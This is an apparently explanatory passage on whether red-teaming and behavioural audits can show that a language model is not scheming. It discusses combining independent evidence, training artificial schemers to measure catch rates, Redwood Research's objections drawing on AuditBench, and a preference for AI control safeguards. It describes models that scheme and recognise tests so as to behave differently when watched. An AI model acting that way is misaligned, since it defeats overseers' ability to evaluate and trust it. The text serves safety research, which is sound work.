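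Red-teaming can supply just part of the factor of 20 if other evidence supplies the rest. Three independent kinds of evidence with factors of 2, 3 and 3, for example, would together give a factor of 18. Audits that begin with real transcripts make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and changing one feature at a time can separate some motives from others. Developers could also train models to scheme, run the same tests on them, and measure how many of them the tests catch.

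This reply shows that behavioural tests can provide more evidence than one clean result would suggest, but it is hard to make the tests independent. A model that recognises one test may recognise the others, and three passes would then be little more evidence than one. Redwood Research also anticipates the proposal to train schemers, and objects that developers would have to be very confident that real schemers resemble the artificial ones. AuditBench supports that objection, because the auditor's success in that study depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. A catch rate measured on one kind of artificial schemer could therefore be badly wrong for a real one.

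Redwood Research would put more effort into AI control, meaning safeguards intended to prevent serious harm even if the model is scheming. It suggests that a responsible developer in a hurry should do some red-teaming but put three times as much effort into other control measures. Developers then have less need to know a model's motives, because a safeguard that blocks a dangerous action works the same way whether the model was scheming or made a mistake.
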